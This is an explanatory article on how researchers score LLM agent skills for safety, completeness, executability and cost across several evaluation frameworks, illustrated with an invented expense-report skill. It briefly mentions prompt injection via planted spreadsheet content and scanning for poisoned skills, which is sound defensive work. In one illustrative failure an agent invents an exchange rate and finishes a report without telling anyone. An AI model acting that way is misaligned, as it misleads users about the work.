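# Measuring the safety and reliability of LLM agent skills across several dimensions

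## What an agent skill is and which qualities are scored

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, with optional scripts and reference files, that an LLM agent loads for a particular kind of task. An LLM agent is a large language model working inside a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, which is the software that gives the model tools, files and a loop in which to act. A skill adds know-how to an agent without changing the underlying model. A company might write one skill for filling in its PDF forms and another for preparing release notes, and any agent that supports the format can use both.

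Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, which the company published as an open standard on December 18 of that year. Public collections then grew fast. *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts about 261,000 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP and more than 500,000 in its own repository. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers choose among these skills mostly by README file, star counts and downloads. These signals are easy to fake. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how 4,000 bogus downloads inflated the ranking of the ClawHub registry's most-downloaded skill, which had nine vulnerabilities. Researchers have since begun to score the skills themselves, usually on several separate qualities, or dimensions.

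### The package and its three stages of use

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file begins with metadata that holds a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow in Markdown, and the specification sets no rules for their form. By convention, code goes in a scripts subfolder, longer documents in references, and templates or data in assets.

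An agent loads this material in three stages. During discovery, it sees only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one). During activation, when a task appears to match a description, it reads the whole of SKILL.md, which Agent Skills advises authors to keep under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens. During execution, it follows the instructions, opening other files and running scripts as the task requires. In Anthropic's example, a PDF skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill. Claude can also run the skill's Python script to extract the form fields without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

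Each stage can fail in a different way. The specification's example of a poor description, "Helps with PDFs", gives an agent very little to match against a request. A well-described skill can still contain a bad procedure, or a sound one that depends on a script that crashes.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill formally as S = (C, π, T, R), which distinguishes it from related concepts such as tools and prompt templates. C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test on the agent's observation and goal. The policy π selects the next action, or another skill, from the current observation and the history. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, parameters and a return type. A tool, such as a web search or a file-write function, performs one operation with fixed inputs and outputs and makes no decisions.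 A skill may call several tools in sequence and then stop. A skill may also contain a prompt template, which is static text with no applicability test or stopping condition.

The folder format fits this definition loosely. The description serves as C, and the instructions and scripts supply π. The specification has no field for parameters, return types or T, so a SKILL.md file can be valid without explaining what finished work looks like.

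### An invented example: the expense-report skill

The following skill is invented. It reads an expense spreadsheet, runs a script and writes a report.

```
expense-report/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/summarize.py
  references/policy.md
  assets/template.md

SKILL.md
---
name: expense-report
description: Totals an expense spreadsheet by category, flags
  claims over the policy limit and writes a one-page report.
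  Use when the user supplies an expense spreadsheet.
---
1. Check that the sheet has the columns date, employee,
   category, amount and currency.
2. Run scripts/summarize.py on the sheet.
3. Compare the flagged claims with references/policy.md.
4. Fill in assets/template.md and save it as report.md.
```

The skill has some deliberate faults. Its script needs a Python library and contacts a public exchange-rate website to convert foreign currencies, but SKILL.md mentions neither. The spending limit appears in both policy.md and the script, so changing it requires two edits. The skill also has no instructions for a row with no amount. The official validator would still pass the skill because it checks only the metadata and the naming rules.

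### SkillNet's five dimensions

SkillNet is an open repository and toolkit for skills. Liang and colleagues define five dimensions for it, and the expense-report skill gives a reviewer something to find under each:

- Safety covers hazardous operations, such as deleting files without authorization, and resistance to prompt injection, which is text that someone plants to redirect an agent. A reviewer would look at the exchange-rate request, and at what happens if a spreadsheet cell contains a command.
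- Completeness means that the skill includes every critical step and states its prerequisites, dependencies and constraints. The unmentioned library counts against it.
- Executability means that agents can carry the skill out in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without running into ambiguous instructions or calls to tools that do not exist.
- Maintainability is about modularity, and about whether someone can update the skill locally without breaking whatever depends on it. The duplicated spending limit is a small defect of this sort.
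- Cost-awareness concerns the overhead of execution in time, computing resources and API fees.

Every dimension gets a grade of Good, Average or Poor. Most of the evidence comes from an LLM judge, a language model that grades against a written rubric. In a check on 200 skills, its grades closely matched those of human annotators. For executability, SkillNet also runs the skill in a sandbox, but only if it contains code or tool calls. The cost-awareness grade comes mainly from the judge's reading, so it is closer to an estimate than a measurement. Liang and colleagues present the safety grade as a signal for curating a large repository, not as a replacement for security validation before deployment, and they concede that it catches only some deliberately poisoned skills.

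### One word, several meanings

Other groups divide quality differently. Jiang and colleagues propose correctness, robustness, efficiency, generalization and safety. SkillAudit, by Yu and colleagues, reports on utility, efficiency and cost, and safety risk. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents ACES, which has one set of dimensions for the skill document and another for live runs. NVIDIA, where they work, publishes its open-source implementation, SkillEvaluator. *SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses nine dimensions. The table sorts all of these dimensions by the question each one answers.

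| Question | Liang and colleagues: SkillNet | Jiang and colleagues: SoK | Yu and colleagues: SkillAudit | Kevin and colleagues: ACES, document | Kevin and colleagues: ACES, live runs | Sun and colleagues: SkillCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it cause harm? | Safety | Safety | Safety risk | Separate security scan | Security | Capability-boundary handling |
| Are the instructions complete and coherent? | Completeness | – | – | Correctness, reliability | – | Structural completeness, description-content consistency, behavior-chain semantic consistency |
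| Will an agent find it and carry it out? | Executability | – | – | Discoverability | Discoverability | – |
| Does the work come out right? | – | Correctness | Utility | – | Correctness, effectiveness | – |
| Does it hold up when conditions change? | Partly under safety | Robustness, generalization | – | – | – | Cross-model robustness, intent-perturbation stability |
| Is it a well-bounded unit that someone can update? | Maintainability | – | – | – | – | Task abstraction granularity |
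| What does it cost to use? | Cost-awareness | Efficiency | Efficiency, cost | Efficiency | Efficiency | Efficiency, conciseness |

Some of the placements are approximate. SkillCT's capability-boundary handling, for instance, tests whether a model turns down unrelated and oversized requests as well as unsafe ones. Task abstraction granularity concerns whether a skill covers a sensible amount of work, rather than a single operation or a collection of unrelated functions. This is only one part of what makes a skill easy to maintain.

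"Correctness" is the most misleading term in the table because it has three different meanings. For Jiang and colleagues, it means that the skill achieves its intended outcome, preferably as confirmed by a verifier, a program that checks the final result. In the ACES document score, it covers things such as complete metadata, a name that matches the folder, and the presence of an instructions section. This score could be perfect even if the expense script added up the wrong column. In live runs, an LLM judge answers five yes-or-no questions about the agent's final answer, and ACES correctness is the share answered yes.

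SkillAudit, SkillCT and ACES measure efficiency differently. SkillAudit measures how much time and how many tokens the skill saves compared with running the agent without it. SkillCT scores prompt tokens, planned steps, response time and the number of tools against preset ranges. An expense skill that needs 1,500 tokens and four steps falls well within SkillCT's preferred ranges, but it would still score lower on SkillAudit if the agent finished faster without it. ACES scores the skill's document on text length, repeated lines and nested references, and scores live runs on whether the agent opened only the permitted skills and how many of its tool calls were productive.

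Robustness means different things in different papers. Jiang and colleagues use it to mean reliable performance under varied inputs and environments. SkillNet's definition of safety includes robustness against adversarial manipulation. In SkillCT, cross-model robustness is the extent to which four models give similar answers about whether the skill applies, how many steps to take and which tools to use. Four models that agree on the same mistaken plan would therefore score well.

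Frameworks also define completeness differently, though the difference is smaller. SkillNet defines it by whether the critical steps are present, while SkillCT's structural completeness score adds up points for elements such as section headings, a code block and a mention of error handling. Comparing two scores with the same name therefore requires checking how each framework computes them, which depends on the kind of evidence it uses.

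### Four kinds of evidence

Rule checks need the least computation. A program inspects the files for required fields, section headings, length limits or dangerous commands, and returns the same result every time. ACES applies about fifty such rules to the document in milliseconds, without calling a model. Such rules don't assess meaning. Kevin and colleagues point out that the instruction "handle errors appropriately" satisfies a rule that searches for error-handling vocabulary, although it doesn't specify what an agent should do.

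An LLM judge can catch that, and it can also assess whether a description would attract the right requests or detect a harmful intention in ordinary prose. However, the scores depend on which model is the judge. When Kevin and colleagues rotated three judge models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and an in-house model with 9 billion parameters) over 145 skills, the strictest and the most lenient differed by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, though the relative order of the skills mostly held. A judge that only reads the package also cannot observe whether an agent will select the skill, pass the right arguments to its script or interpret the output correctly. For the expense skill, it might flag a possible missing library, but it would not observe the crash.

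A sandboxed run gives an agent the skill in an isolated environment and records the trajectory, which is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results. This record shows both the crash and the request to the exchange-rate site. Yu and colleagues use such runs to distinguish whether a risk exists from whether it can be exploited, since an agent may recognize a dangerous instruction and refuse it. To grade a run, Jiang and colleagues favor deterministic checks of the outcome over opinions about the agent's reasoning, while SkillAudit uses an LLM judge to mark the output against a checklist. A sandboxed run covers only the models and tasks chosen for it, so a clean trajectory is weak evidence about rare failures.

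A score labeled "dynamic" may not be based on finished work. SkillCT sends requests to models and calls this dynamic assessment, but its robustness formulas compare only the plans and tool choices the models return.

Success in a sandbox also doesn't show how much the skill contributed, since a capable model may total a spreadsheet well without it. A paired run measures that contribution by giving an agent the same task with and without the skill and holding everything else fixed. The difference between the two scores is the gain. If the agent produces a correct expense report both times, the skill has worked, but its gain in correctness is zero. ACES keeps any supporting or decoy skills in both conditions, so the agent still has to choose among skills when the target skill is absent.

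Paired runs are the most direct evidence of usefulness, but they require many runs. Testing one skill on four harnesses and five tasks, with three attempts each, takes 120 runs because every attempt is made both with and without the skill. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In ACES, the skill's author usually supplies them. SkillAudit generates tasks that target what the skill offers and the unaided agent lacks, which makes a difference easier to detect but probably overstates the skill's usefulness in everyday work. Paired runs reveal little about how easily a skill can be maintained, because they test a fixed package on fixed tasks.

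### Three statistics for judging the scores

Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items. Spearman's version runs from -1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. If five skills rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a document score and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on gain, the differences in rank are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. With n items and no ties, the formula is 1 - 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² - 1)), which here gives 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. If the gain ranks were 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 instead, the squares would add up to 16 and the correlation would be 0.2.

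That lower figure is close to the rank correlation of 0.14 that Kevin and colleagues found between the rule-based document score and the LLM judge's score across their 145 skills. They conclude that the two methods capture different aspects of quality. This is plausible, but the rule-based scores are so close together, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, that a little noise changes many ranks. Part of the disagreement may just be noise.

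Recall and the false-positive rate describe scanners that flag malicious skills. Suppose 50 of 1,000 skills are malicious. If a scanner flags 45 of the 50, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless skills, its false-positive rate is 10%. Only 45 of the 140 flagged skills, about a third, are then malicious, even though both rates look respectable. This share is the scanner's precision, and at the same recall and false-positive rate, it falls as malicious skills become rarer.

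Yu and colleagues tested SkillAudit's scanner, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 packages with deliberately inserted risks. It found 169 of the 186 inserted risks, a recall of 90.9%. Of its 219 reports, 50 were false alarms, so its precision was 77.2%. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, which would require a count of the harmless cases the scanner could have flagged. The test packages also had an unusually high number of risks, with more than six inserted in each on average. The same scanner reported no risks in 128 of 226 real skills. Among skills with so few risks, false alarms could make up a much larger share of the warnings than they did in the test.

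## Completeness of the skill document

A complete skill document covers steps, prerequisites, dependencies, constraints and error handling (what the agent should do when a step fails). Liang and colleagues include the first four in their definition of completeness for SkillNet. ACES, SkillCT and *SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), another framework for scoring the document, also check for error handling.

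The expense-report skill is partly complete by this definition. Its four steps run from the spreadsheet to the finished report, and the first step lists the columns that the sheet needs. The skill document does not cover the Python library, the internet connection or a row with no amount.

### Length, clarity and correctness

A longer skill document is not necessarily more complete. Two more sentences would close the gaps in the expense skill, but a thousand lines of accounting background would not. Extra text also uses up the agent's context and can distract it from the task. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) raise this concern in *From Anatomy to Smells*. They read 238 SKILL.md files from popular repositories and identified 44 kinds of content, in 13 broader groups. They then used 29 online sources of writing advice to derive 26 "skill smells", each the opposite of a recommended practice. Some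 smells concern excess, such as a file over 5,000 words or low-level detail that belongs in a reference file or a script.

Hong and colleagues report that over 99% of the files have at least one smell. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each file was checked for 26 smells. If each smell occurred independently in one file out of five, 99.7% of files would have at least one. The figure doesn't measure how serious the smells are, and a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked for 21 of the 26.

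A complete document can also be unclear or incorrect. Step 3 of the expense skill has the agent compare the flagged claims with the policy, but doesn't explain what to do with a claim that the policy allows. If policy.md contained last year's spending limit, the document would still include every step, but the report would be wrong.

Han and colleagues try to remove the effect of length from the score mathematically. They start with pairs of documents that are as similar as possible, except that one is weaker in a single property, such as its coverage of failures. A frozen language model, Qwen3.5-9B, turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state. The average difference between the vectors of the stronger and weaker versions gives a direction for that property, and a new document's score is how far its vector extends in that direction.

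Longer or more heavily formatted documents may also shift the vector, so Han and colleagues use a second direction, the unit vector u, for these unwanted features. They replace each difference Δ with Δ - (Δ · u)u, which removes the part that lies along u.

The method separated stronger from weaker versions in 518 documents that it had not used for training, though some properties were much harder to distinguish than others. The two groups were on average 1.94 standard deviations apart for how clearly the document describes when to use the skill, 1.10 for failure awareness, and 0.86 for explicit inputs and outputs. The gap was smallest for workflow integrity, which is whether the document covers the input, processing and output stages. It was 0.75, which leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. Han and colleagues suggest that workflow and input-output information is harder to score because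 it is spread across the document. Omissions in real skills may be even harder to detect, since the weaker versions in the test were deliberately made to differ from the stronger ones.

### Rules and a judge in ACES

ACES scores the document twice, once with rules and once with an LLM judge. The roughly fifty rules fall into four dimensions. Each dimension starts at 100 points and loses points for every finding, depending on the finding's severity. The overall score is 0.35 × correctness + 0.25 × discoverability + 0.25 × reliability + 0.15 × efficiency, and the default pass mark is 70.

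Completeness is checked under more than one dimension. Correctness includes the check for an instructions section, while reliability covers sections on prerequisites, limitations and troubleshooting, and words associated with error handling. Under the weights used, a strong result in one dimension can make up for a weak one in another. A skill that scored zero for reliability and 100 for everything else would get 75 and pass, even though it might have none of those three sections.

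Kevin and colleagues list the families of rules but not the size of each deduction, so a hand count can only show where the expense skill would lose points. Its metadata has no version, author, tags or tools. It has no headings, so it would count as having no sections on instructions, prerequisites, limitations or troubleshooting. The description contains the trigger words "use" and "when", and at 158 characters it is only slightly over the preferred 50 to 150.

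The judge reads SKILL.md, any script content supplied with it, and the results of the rule checks. It then gives a score from 0 to 10 on each of nine criteria:

- clarity of the description
- clarity of the instructions
- quality of the examples
- completeness of the documentation
- definition of the skill's scope
- professional tone
- whether a realistic request would lead an agent to the skill
- completeness of the workflow
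- quality of the error handling

A tenth criterion, structural coherence, applies when the judge also receives scripts or reference files. It measures whether the rule results match what the judge sees.

The criteria closest to completeness as defined here are documentation completeness, scope, workflow completeness and error handling. The workflow completeness criterion requires error paths and cleanup as well as the main sequence, so the expense skill would probably lose points on it despite its orderly steps.

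### Text statistics in SkillCT

SkillCT's static assessment needs no judge. Sun and colleagues calculate structural completeness from thirteen yes-or-no criteria. The score is the total weight of the criteria that a skill meets, divided by 20, the sum of all the weights. The expense skill scores as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Expense skill |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata block | 2.0 | Yes |
| Name | 1.5 | Yes |
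| Description over 10 characters | 2.5 | Yes |
| Description of 10 to 500 characters | 1.0 | Yes |
| Body over 50 characters | 2.0 | Yes |
| At least two second-level headings | 1.5 | No |
| Workflow or procedure | 2.0 | Yes |
| Code block | 1.0 | No |
| Constraints or limitations | 2.0 | No |
| Error handling | 1.5 | No |
| Input, output or format information | 1.5 | Yes |
| Prerequisites or dependencies | 1.0 | No |
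| Supporting scripts | 0.5 | Yes |
| Total | 20.0 | 13.0 |

The result is 13/20, or 0.65. That is below the average of 0.780 for the 4,098 public skills in SkillCT's reference set, and just under the 0.675 cutoff for the lowest quarter.

The score depends heavily on material that most skills have anyway. The first five criteria are worth 9 of the 20 points, so a file with a name, a reasonable description and two sentences of text gets 0.45. Prerequisites are worth only one point. Naming the library and the internet connection in the expense skill, and explaining how to treat a row with no amount, would raise its score to 0.775.

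An author could raise the score without adding anything useful. Two headings, an arbitrary code block and the lines "Limitations: none known", "Prerequisites: see the script" and "Handle errors appropriately" would probably earn full marks, but an agent using this version would still find the library missing.

Conciseness has a separate score, with five parts:

0.25 × length + 0.20 × (1 - repeated lines) + 0.20 × unique lines + 0.20 × character variety + 0.15 × (1 - empty lines)

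The length part is 1.0 for a body of 30 to 300 lines and lower for shorter or longer ones. The expense skill's body has five lines, so it gets 0.3 for length, the same as a body of 1,500 lines. It has no repeated or empty lines, and its character variety is about 0.88. Its total is therefore 0.075 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.176 + 0.15, or about 0.80. This is below the average conciseness score of 0.874, because the formula also penalizes bodies that are too short.

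The third static score, description-content consistency, measures how much wording the description shares with the body:

0.30 × keywords + 0.30 × TF-IDF similarity + 0.20 × word pairs + 0.10 × headings + 0.10 × overall overlap

TF-IDF similarity compares how often words occur in two texts and gives more weight to words found in only one of them. Without common words such as "the", the expense skill's description has about fifteen distinct words. Four of them, "category", "claims", "policy" and "report", also appear in the body, so keyword coverage is 0.27. The two texts share no word pairs, and there are no headings to match. TF-IDF similarity is about 0.06. The formula multiplies overall overlap by ten and caps the result at one, which this skill reaches. Keyword coverage adds about 0.08 to the score, TF-IDF similarity 0.02 and overall overlap 0.10, for a total of about 0.20, compared with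 an average of 0.565.

Yet the description fairly describes what the instructions do. The formula cannot match "spreadsheet" with "sheet", or "flags" with "flagged". An author could raise the score by copying phrases from the description into the steps, but this would not help a reader who already understood the steps.

### Why the two ACES scores disagree

The ACES scan covered 145 skills from enterprise repositories and public catalogs. With a pass mark of 70 for both, 94.5% of the skills passed the rule checks and 86.2% passed the judge. The rule-based scores ranged from 61 to 98, and only 48.9% of skills reached 80.

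The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.14, with an approximate 95% interval of -0.02 to 0.30, which is compatible with no relationship or a weak one. The judge graded with the rule results as context, which should, if anything, have brought the two scores closer together.

Kevin and colleagues describe two kinds of disagreement: some skills have all the expected fields but vague instructions, and others have detailed instructions but incomplete metadata. The choice of rules probably also contributes. Of the 145 skills, 99.3% declare no tools in their metadata, 97.9% have no limitations section, 97.2% name no author and 91.7% have no tags. Deducting points for something nearly every skill lacks lowers most scores but barely changes their order. The author's name and the tags also have little to do with whether an agent can follow the instructions.

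The pass rate also depends on which model is the judge. The strictest and most lenient judges differ by 1.5 points, so a skill that scores 7.5 with the most lenient could score 6.0 with the strictest and fall below a pass mark of 7. These scores are therefore safer for comparing skills under one judge than for enforcing a fixed standard across several.

### Agreement with human readers

SkillNet's check on 200 randomly chosen skills has the strongest reported agreement between an automated judge and people. Three annotators with PhD-level training in computer science graded the skills independently. Liang and colleagues compared the annotators' grades with the model's using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This measure gives larger disagreements more weight, so on SkillNet's three-level scale, confusing Good with Poor counts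 four times as much as confusing Good with Average.

Kappa was above 0.90 on all five dimensions, and the mean error was below 0.03. If the grades are coded as 0, 1 and 2, a mean error of 0.03 over 200 skills equals six grades that are one level off. This is unusually close agreement for a judgment about quality. It may be partly due to the coarse scale and to most skills in the repository being rated Good or Average. Both statistics compare people with the model, so they don't measure how often the three annotators agreed with one another.

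Medical experts agreed far less in *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026). The study evaluates an audit tool of the same name, which its authors developed at the company AIPOCH and Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Two experts scored each of 75 medical research skills from 0 to 100 and placed it in one of four categories, from Production Ready to Reject. Their judgments differed enough to require adjudication for 48 skills (64%).

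The raters' scores were 13.8 points apart on average, and 50.6 points apart in one case. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, was 0.300, where 1 would mean identical scores. All 15 skills for academic writing needed adjudication, compared with one of the 15 for designing research protocols.

These figures don't measure disagreement about documents alone, because the experts also ran the skills and judged their output. The experts had no joint training on the rubric and recorded their ratings in different formats. One of the two "experts" was two people who divided the skills between them. A clearer rubric and some practice would probably have improved agreement. Even so, the gap between this study and SkillNet's is a reason not to assume that a kappa above 0.90 would hold for specialist skills or finer scales.

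Hou and colleagues point out that MedSkillAudit's scores agreed more closely with the average of the two experts' scores than the experts agreed with each other, with intraclass correlations of 0.449 and 0.300. However, averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual noise, which makes the average easier to match. A third expert as reliable as the first two would be expected to reach about 0.36 against the same average, well within the interval around the tool's result (0.250 to 0.610). On the four release categories, the tool did slightly worse than the experts, matching their consensus exactly for 29.3% of skills, while the experts matched each other for 37.3%.

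The tool sometimes gave high scores to skills with a complete structure that the experts marked down for shallow reasoning or a narrow range of uses. Its overall score gives 40% weight to a document and code score and 60% to a score from test runs. In the three technical categories, the test-run score tracked the experts' consensus more closely than the document and code score did. A separate check of generated code also found six skills whose documentation appeared complete but whose code didn't work.

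SkillCT's comparison with human ratings covers 140 skills, ten from each of its 14 categories. Three annotators scored each skill on all nine dimensions, and Sun and colleagues averaged their ratings. For structural completeness, the human average was 0.814 and the formula's was 0.806. Sun and colleagues compare only the averages in this test, and these can match even if the annotators and the formula give high scores to different skills.

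The averages were much further apart for description-content consistency, at 0.919 for people and 0.567 for the formula. Annotators tended to give credit when a description conveyed the skill's general purpose, even if its details didn't match the instructions. The formula counts shared words, so it gives a low score to a sound description that uses different words, as it did with the expense skill. The human scores seem more relevant to an agent choosing a skill, although annotators could also be too forgiving about missing details.

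Capability-boundary handling shows a large gap in the other direction. Annotators gave it an average of 0.554, largely because many skills didn't state their limits. When Sun and colleagues sent unsuitable requests to models equipped with the skills, the average was 0.916, since the models often turned the requests down anyway. Annotators judged what the document contained, while the tests also reflected the models' own ability to recognize a bad request. A missing limit may therefore do little harm with some models but much more with less careful ones.

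Agreement between reviewers shows that they apply a rubric consistently. Two reviewers might read the expense skill, notice the missing library and both grade it Average. If the script also adds up the wrong column, neither grade reflects that error.

Evidence is mixed on whether document scores predict how well a skill works. Kevin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores and gain, whereas Han and colleagues report correlations of about 0.78 in a different test. In the ACES study, one enterprise skill passed both document checks, scoring 82.8 on the rules and 75 from the judge, but only a live run showed that it lacked guidance on checking and retrying a pending operation.

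## Executability by an agent

A skill is executable if an agent can carry it out from start to finish in the environment where it runs. The agent has to find the skill, read its instructions, call the right script with valid arguments, have the software and access the script needs, and recover from failures. A complete document helps with some of these steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed at any of them.

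Suppose the author of the expense-report skill fills the gaps in its document. SKILL.md now names the Python library and the exchange-rate website, and it tells the agent to list any row with no amount. The skill can still fail at every link:

1. Finding the skill: an employee uploads march.csv and writes, "Can you get my receipts ready for finance?" The agent doesn't connect this with an "expense spreadsheet" and adds up the file itself.
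2. Reading it: the agent notices the script in the folder and runs it without opening SKILL.md, so it never sees the instruction about rows with no amount.
3. Calling the script: the instructions say to run the script "on the sheet". The script needs the path of the file, but the agent passes the name of a worksheet inside it.
4. Dependencies: the document names the library, but the company's sandbox doesn't have it and blocks new installations.
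5. Recovery: the exchange-rate website doesn't respond. The agent fills in a rate from memory and finishes the report without telling anyone.

Small weaknesses compound along such a chain. If each of the five links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would get through all of them in only 59% of runs. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla et al., 2026) makes a similar calculation for a workflow that needs four skills, where an agent with a 60% chance of opening each one would open all four about 13% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because real steps are not independent and an agent can recover from an earlier mistake.

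### Finding and reading the skill

An agent can do a task correctly without opening the relevant skill, so Lee and colleagues designed a study to measure how often an agent opens it over repeated, identical trials. They plan 20,400 trials with four harnesses and two models. Before the main trials, an agent in Claude Code must open each of four test skills in all 60 of that skill's trials. If the true opening rate were 95%, 60 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. If an agent later fails to open a skill, this test makes it easier to attribute the failure to the changes under study, such as a vaguer description, rather than to a poor match between skill and task.

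In some settings, agents rarely fail to read the skill. *Learning by Doing* (2026), a study of skills compiled from verified records of agent runs, reports that agents read a skill in 93% to 100% of episodes on each of three benchmarks. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reports that most failures came after the agent had read the skill meant for the task. This shows that reading the skill isn't enough, but it doesn't show which later step failed. When agents read the skill in nearly every run, most failures will happen after they read it, whatever the cause.

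*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in 10.0% of the cases where agents had skills, they misapplied or ignored the guidance. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held.

### SkillNet's sandbox check

SkillNet uses an LLM judge and adds a sandbox run only for skills with code or tool calls. The sandbox run could expose a missing library, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent would choose the skill given an employee's vague request.

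In SkillNet's curated repository, a larger share of skills is rated Average for executability than for safety or maintainability, where Good ratings are more common. Liang and colleagues describe executability as the greater challenge and attribute the lower ratings to their strict criteria. The ratings may also be lower because executability is the only one of the five dimensions with a live test, which can find faults that a reader would miss. Safety and maintainability might get lower ratings too if SkillNet tested them the same way.

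### What ACES checks in a trajectory

ACES covers more of the chain because it grades what an agent did with a realistic request. Each test case contains the request, the skill that the agent should use, a reference answer and a list of expected behaviors. It can also name the script that the agent should run. Fixed rules then apply six checks to the trajectory:

| Check | What counts as success | Score |
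|---|---|---|
| Activation | The agent read the expected SKILL.md | Skill execution |
| Script execution | It ran the expected script | Skill execution |
| Workflow order | It read the instructions before acting | Skill execution |
| Error recovery | After a failed tool call, it tried a sensible fix before giving up | Skill execution |
| Routing | It read only the skills allowed for the task | Skill efficiency |
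| Tool efficiency | A high share of its tool calls were productive | Skill efficiency |

The skill execution score is the average of four pass-or-fail checks. Suppose an agent runs the expense script, gets an error, opens SKILL.md and then runs the script correctly. It passes the checks for activation, script execution and error recovery but fails the one for workflow order, so it scores 0.75. If six of its eight tool calls were productive, its tool efficiency is also 0.75.

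The checks can conflict. ACES treats installing a package during the task as waste, along with repeatedly requesting a script's help text and searching the wrong folders. An agent that installs a missing library may therefore gain credit for recovery but lose some for efficiency. Kevin and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may get too little credit for using a valid workflow that the test case doesn't include.

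As defined, script execution depends on which script the agent ran, not on whether the arguments were right. To check the arguments, an author can write an expected behavior, such as "passed the path of the uploaded file to summarize.py", which an LLM judge marks yes or no. Expected behaviors can also test whether the agent recovered adequately. In one enterprise example, an agent worked out that login tokens were missing, but it didn't give the user the authorization address or repeat the check afterwards. The skill had scored 84 and 88 out of 100 on the two document checks.

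ACES reports the skill execution score to skill authors as "discoverability". A skill can therefore get a low discoverability score because the agent ran the wrong script, even if it found the skill immediately. Rewriting the description would not fix that, so an author needs to look at the separate checks first.

### Four types of prompt

The result also depends on how the user phrases the request. ACES can generate four types of test prompt from SKILL.md, following a scheme from OpenAI's Codex team. For the expense skill, they might look like this:

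| Type | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Use expense-report on this spreadsheet." | Whether the skill works when the user names it |
| Implicit | "Total these claims by category and flag any over the limit." | Whether the name and description are enough for the agent to choose it |
| Contextual | "The auditors come on Thursday and I still need a report on our March claims." | Whether the agent still chooses it when the request includes other details |
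| Negative control | "What does the expense-report skill do?" | Whether the agent leaves the skill alone when the request doesn't call for it |

Comparing the results helps to locate a fault. If the explicit prompt works and the implicit one doesn't, the description is the likely problem. If both fail, the fault is probably in a later step. The negative control tests whether the description is too broad. A description such as "Use for any question about spreadsheets or expenses" might do well on the first three prompts but would also trigger the skill for requests it can't handle.

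Kevin and colleagues encourage authors to write their own test cases and treat the generated ones as a starting point. This is sensible because a model that writes prompts from SKILL.md may reuse the file's vocabulary. An employee who has never seen the file is more likely to write about "receipts" than "claims".

### Testing a skill alone and among others

ACES can test a skill in two kinds of workspace. In isolation mode, the target skill is the only one present. In group mode, it shares the workspace with supporting or decoy skills. Kevin and colleagues use the two gains to calculate what they call the routing premium:

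routing premium = gain in group mode - gain in isolation mode

Suppose the expense skill raises an agent's score from 0.50 to 0.80 in isolation, a gain of 0.30. When the skill is in a group, the agent sometimes opens an invoice skill by mistake, and the score rises only from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20. The routing premium is 0.20 - 0.30, or -0.10.

Kevin and colleagues treat a premium near or below zero as a warning that the skill's name and description may not distinguish it from its neighbors. A negative premium is consistent with this, but zero could also mean that the agent chooses correctly every time in both modes. A positive premium is also ambiguous. If the invoice skill misleads the agent when the expense skill is absent, the group baseline might fall to 0.40, which would make the gain larger even if the agent were no better at choosing the expense skill. Readers need the routing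 check and the scores used to calculate each gain to tell these cases apart.

Isolation mode doesn't entirely remove the discovery problem either. Kevin and colleagues reason that an agent with only one skill available must use it or refuse, but the agent could also do the task without the skill.

A separate stress test used five target skills in two harnesses and varied the number of visible skills from 1 to 50. The average gain stayed between 0.133 and 0.149 with up to 20 skills, while the average run time rose from 258 to 451 seconds. With 50 skills, runs took 1,290 seconds on average, and the pass rate with the target skill was 55%, compared with 72.5% when it was the only visible skill. Five target skills are too few to establish a general limit, but adding more visible skills seems to have slowed the agents before it reduced the target skill's benefit.

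### A finished run and a correct result

An agent can pass every execution check and still save a report with the wrong total if the expense script adds the wrong column. It may also misread a correct result when it writes to the user.

ACES therefore has separate measures of the outcome. Goal accuracy is a judgment of whether the whole conversation achieved the user's goal. The accuracy score, which ACES reports to authors as correctness, includes a question about whether the agent identified the correct skill, so it doesn't measure only the outcome. In one technical configuration task, the skill improved activation and some expected behaviors but lowered goal accuracy and efficiency enough to make the overall gain negative.

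The reference answer can be wrong too. After a run, ACES can update a test case by making the agent's final answer the new reference, if that answer fits the author's stated intent. This makes the tests more realistic, but if nobody notices the expense script's mistake, the wrong total could become the standard for later runs.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu et al., 2026) measures the document, the trajectory and the outcome separately. It has 20 tasks in 100 variations and compares human-written skills with skills that language models generate. "Executability" is a document score, the average of GPT-5-mini's grades for the skill's completeness, precision, internal consistency and usefulness beyond a single case. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts the tasks, and a verifier checks each result.

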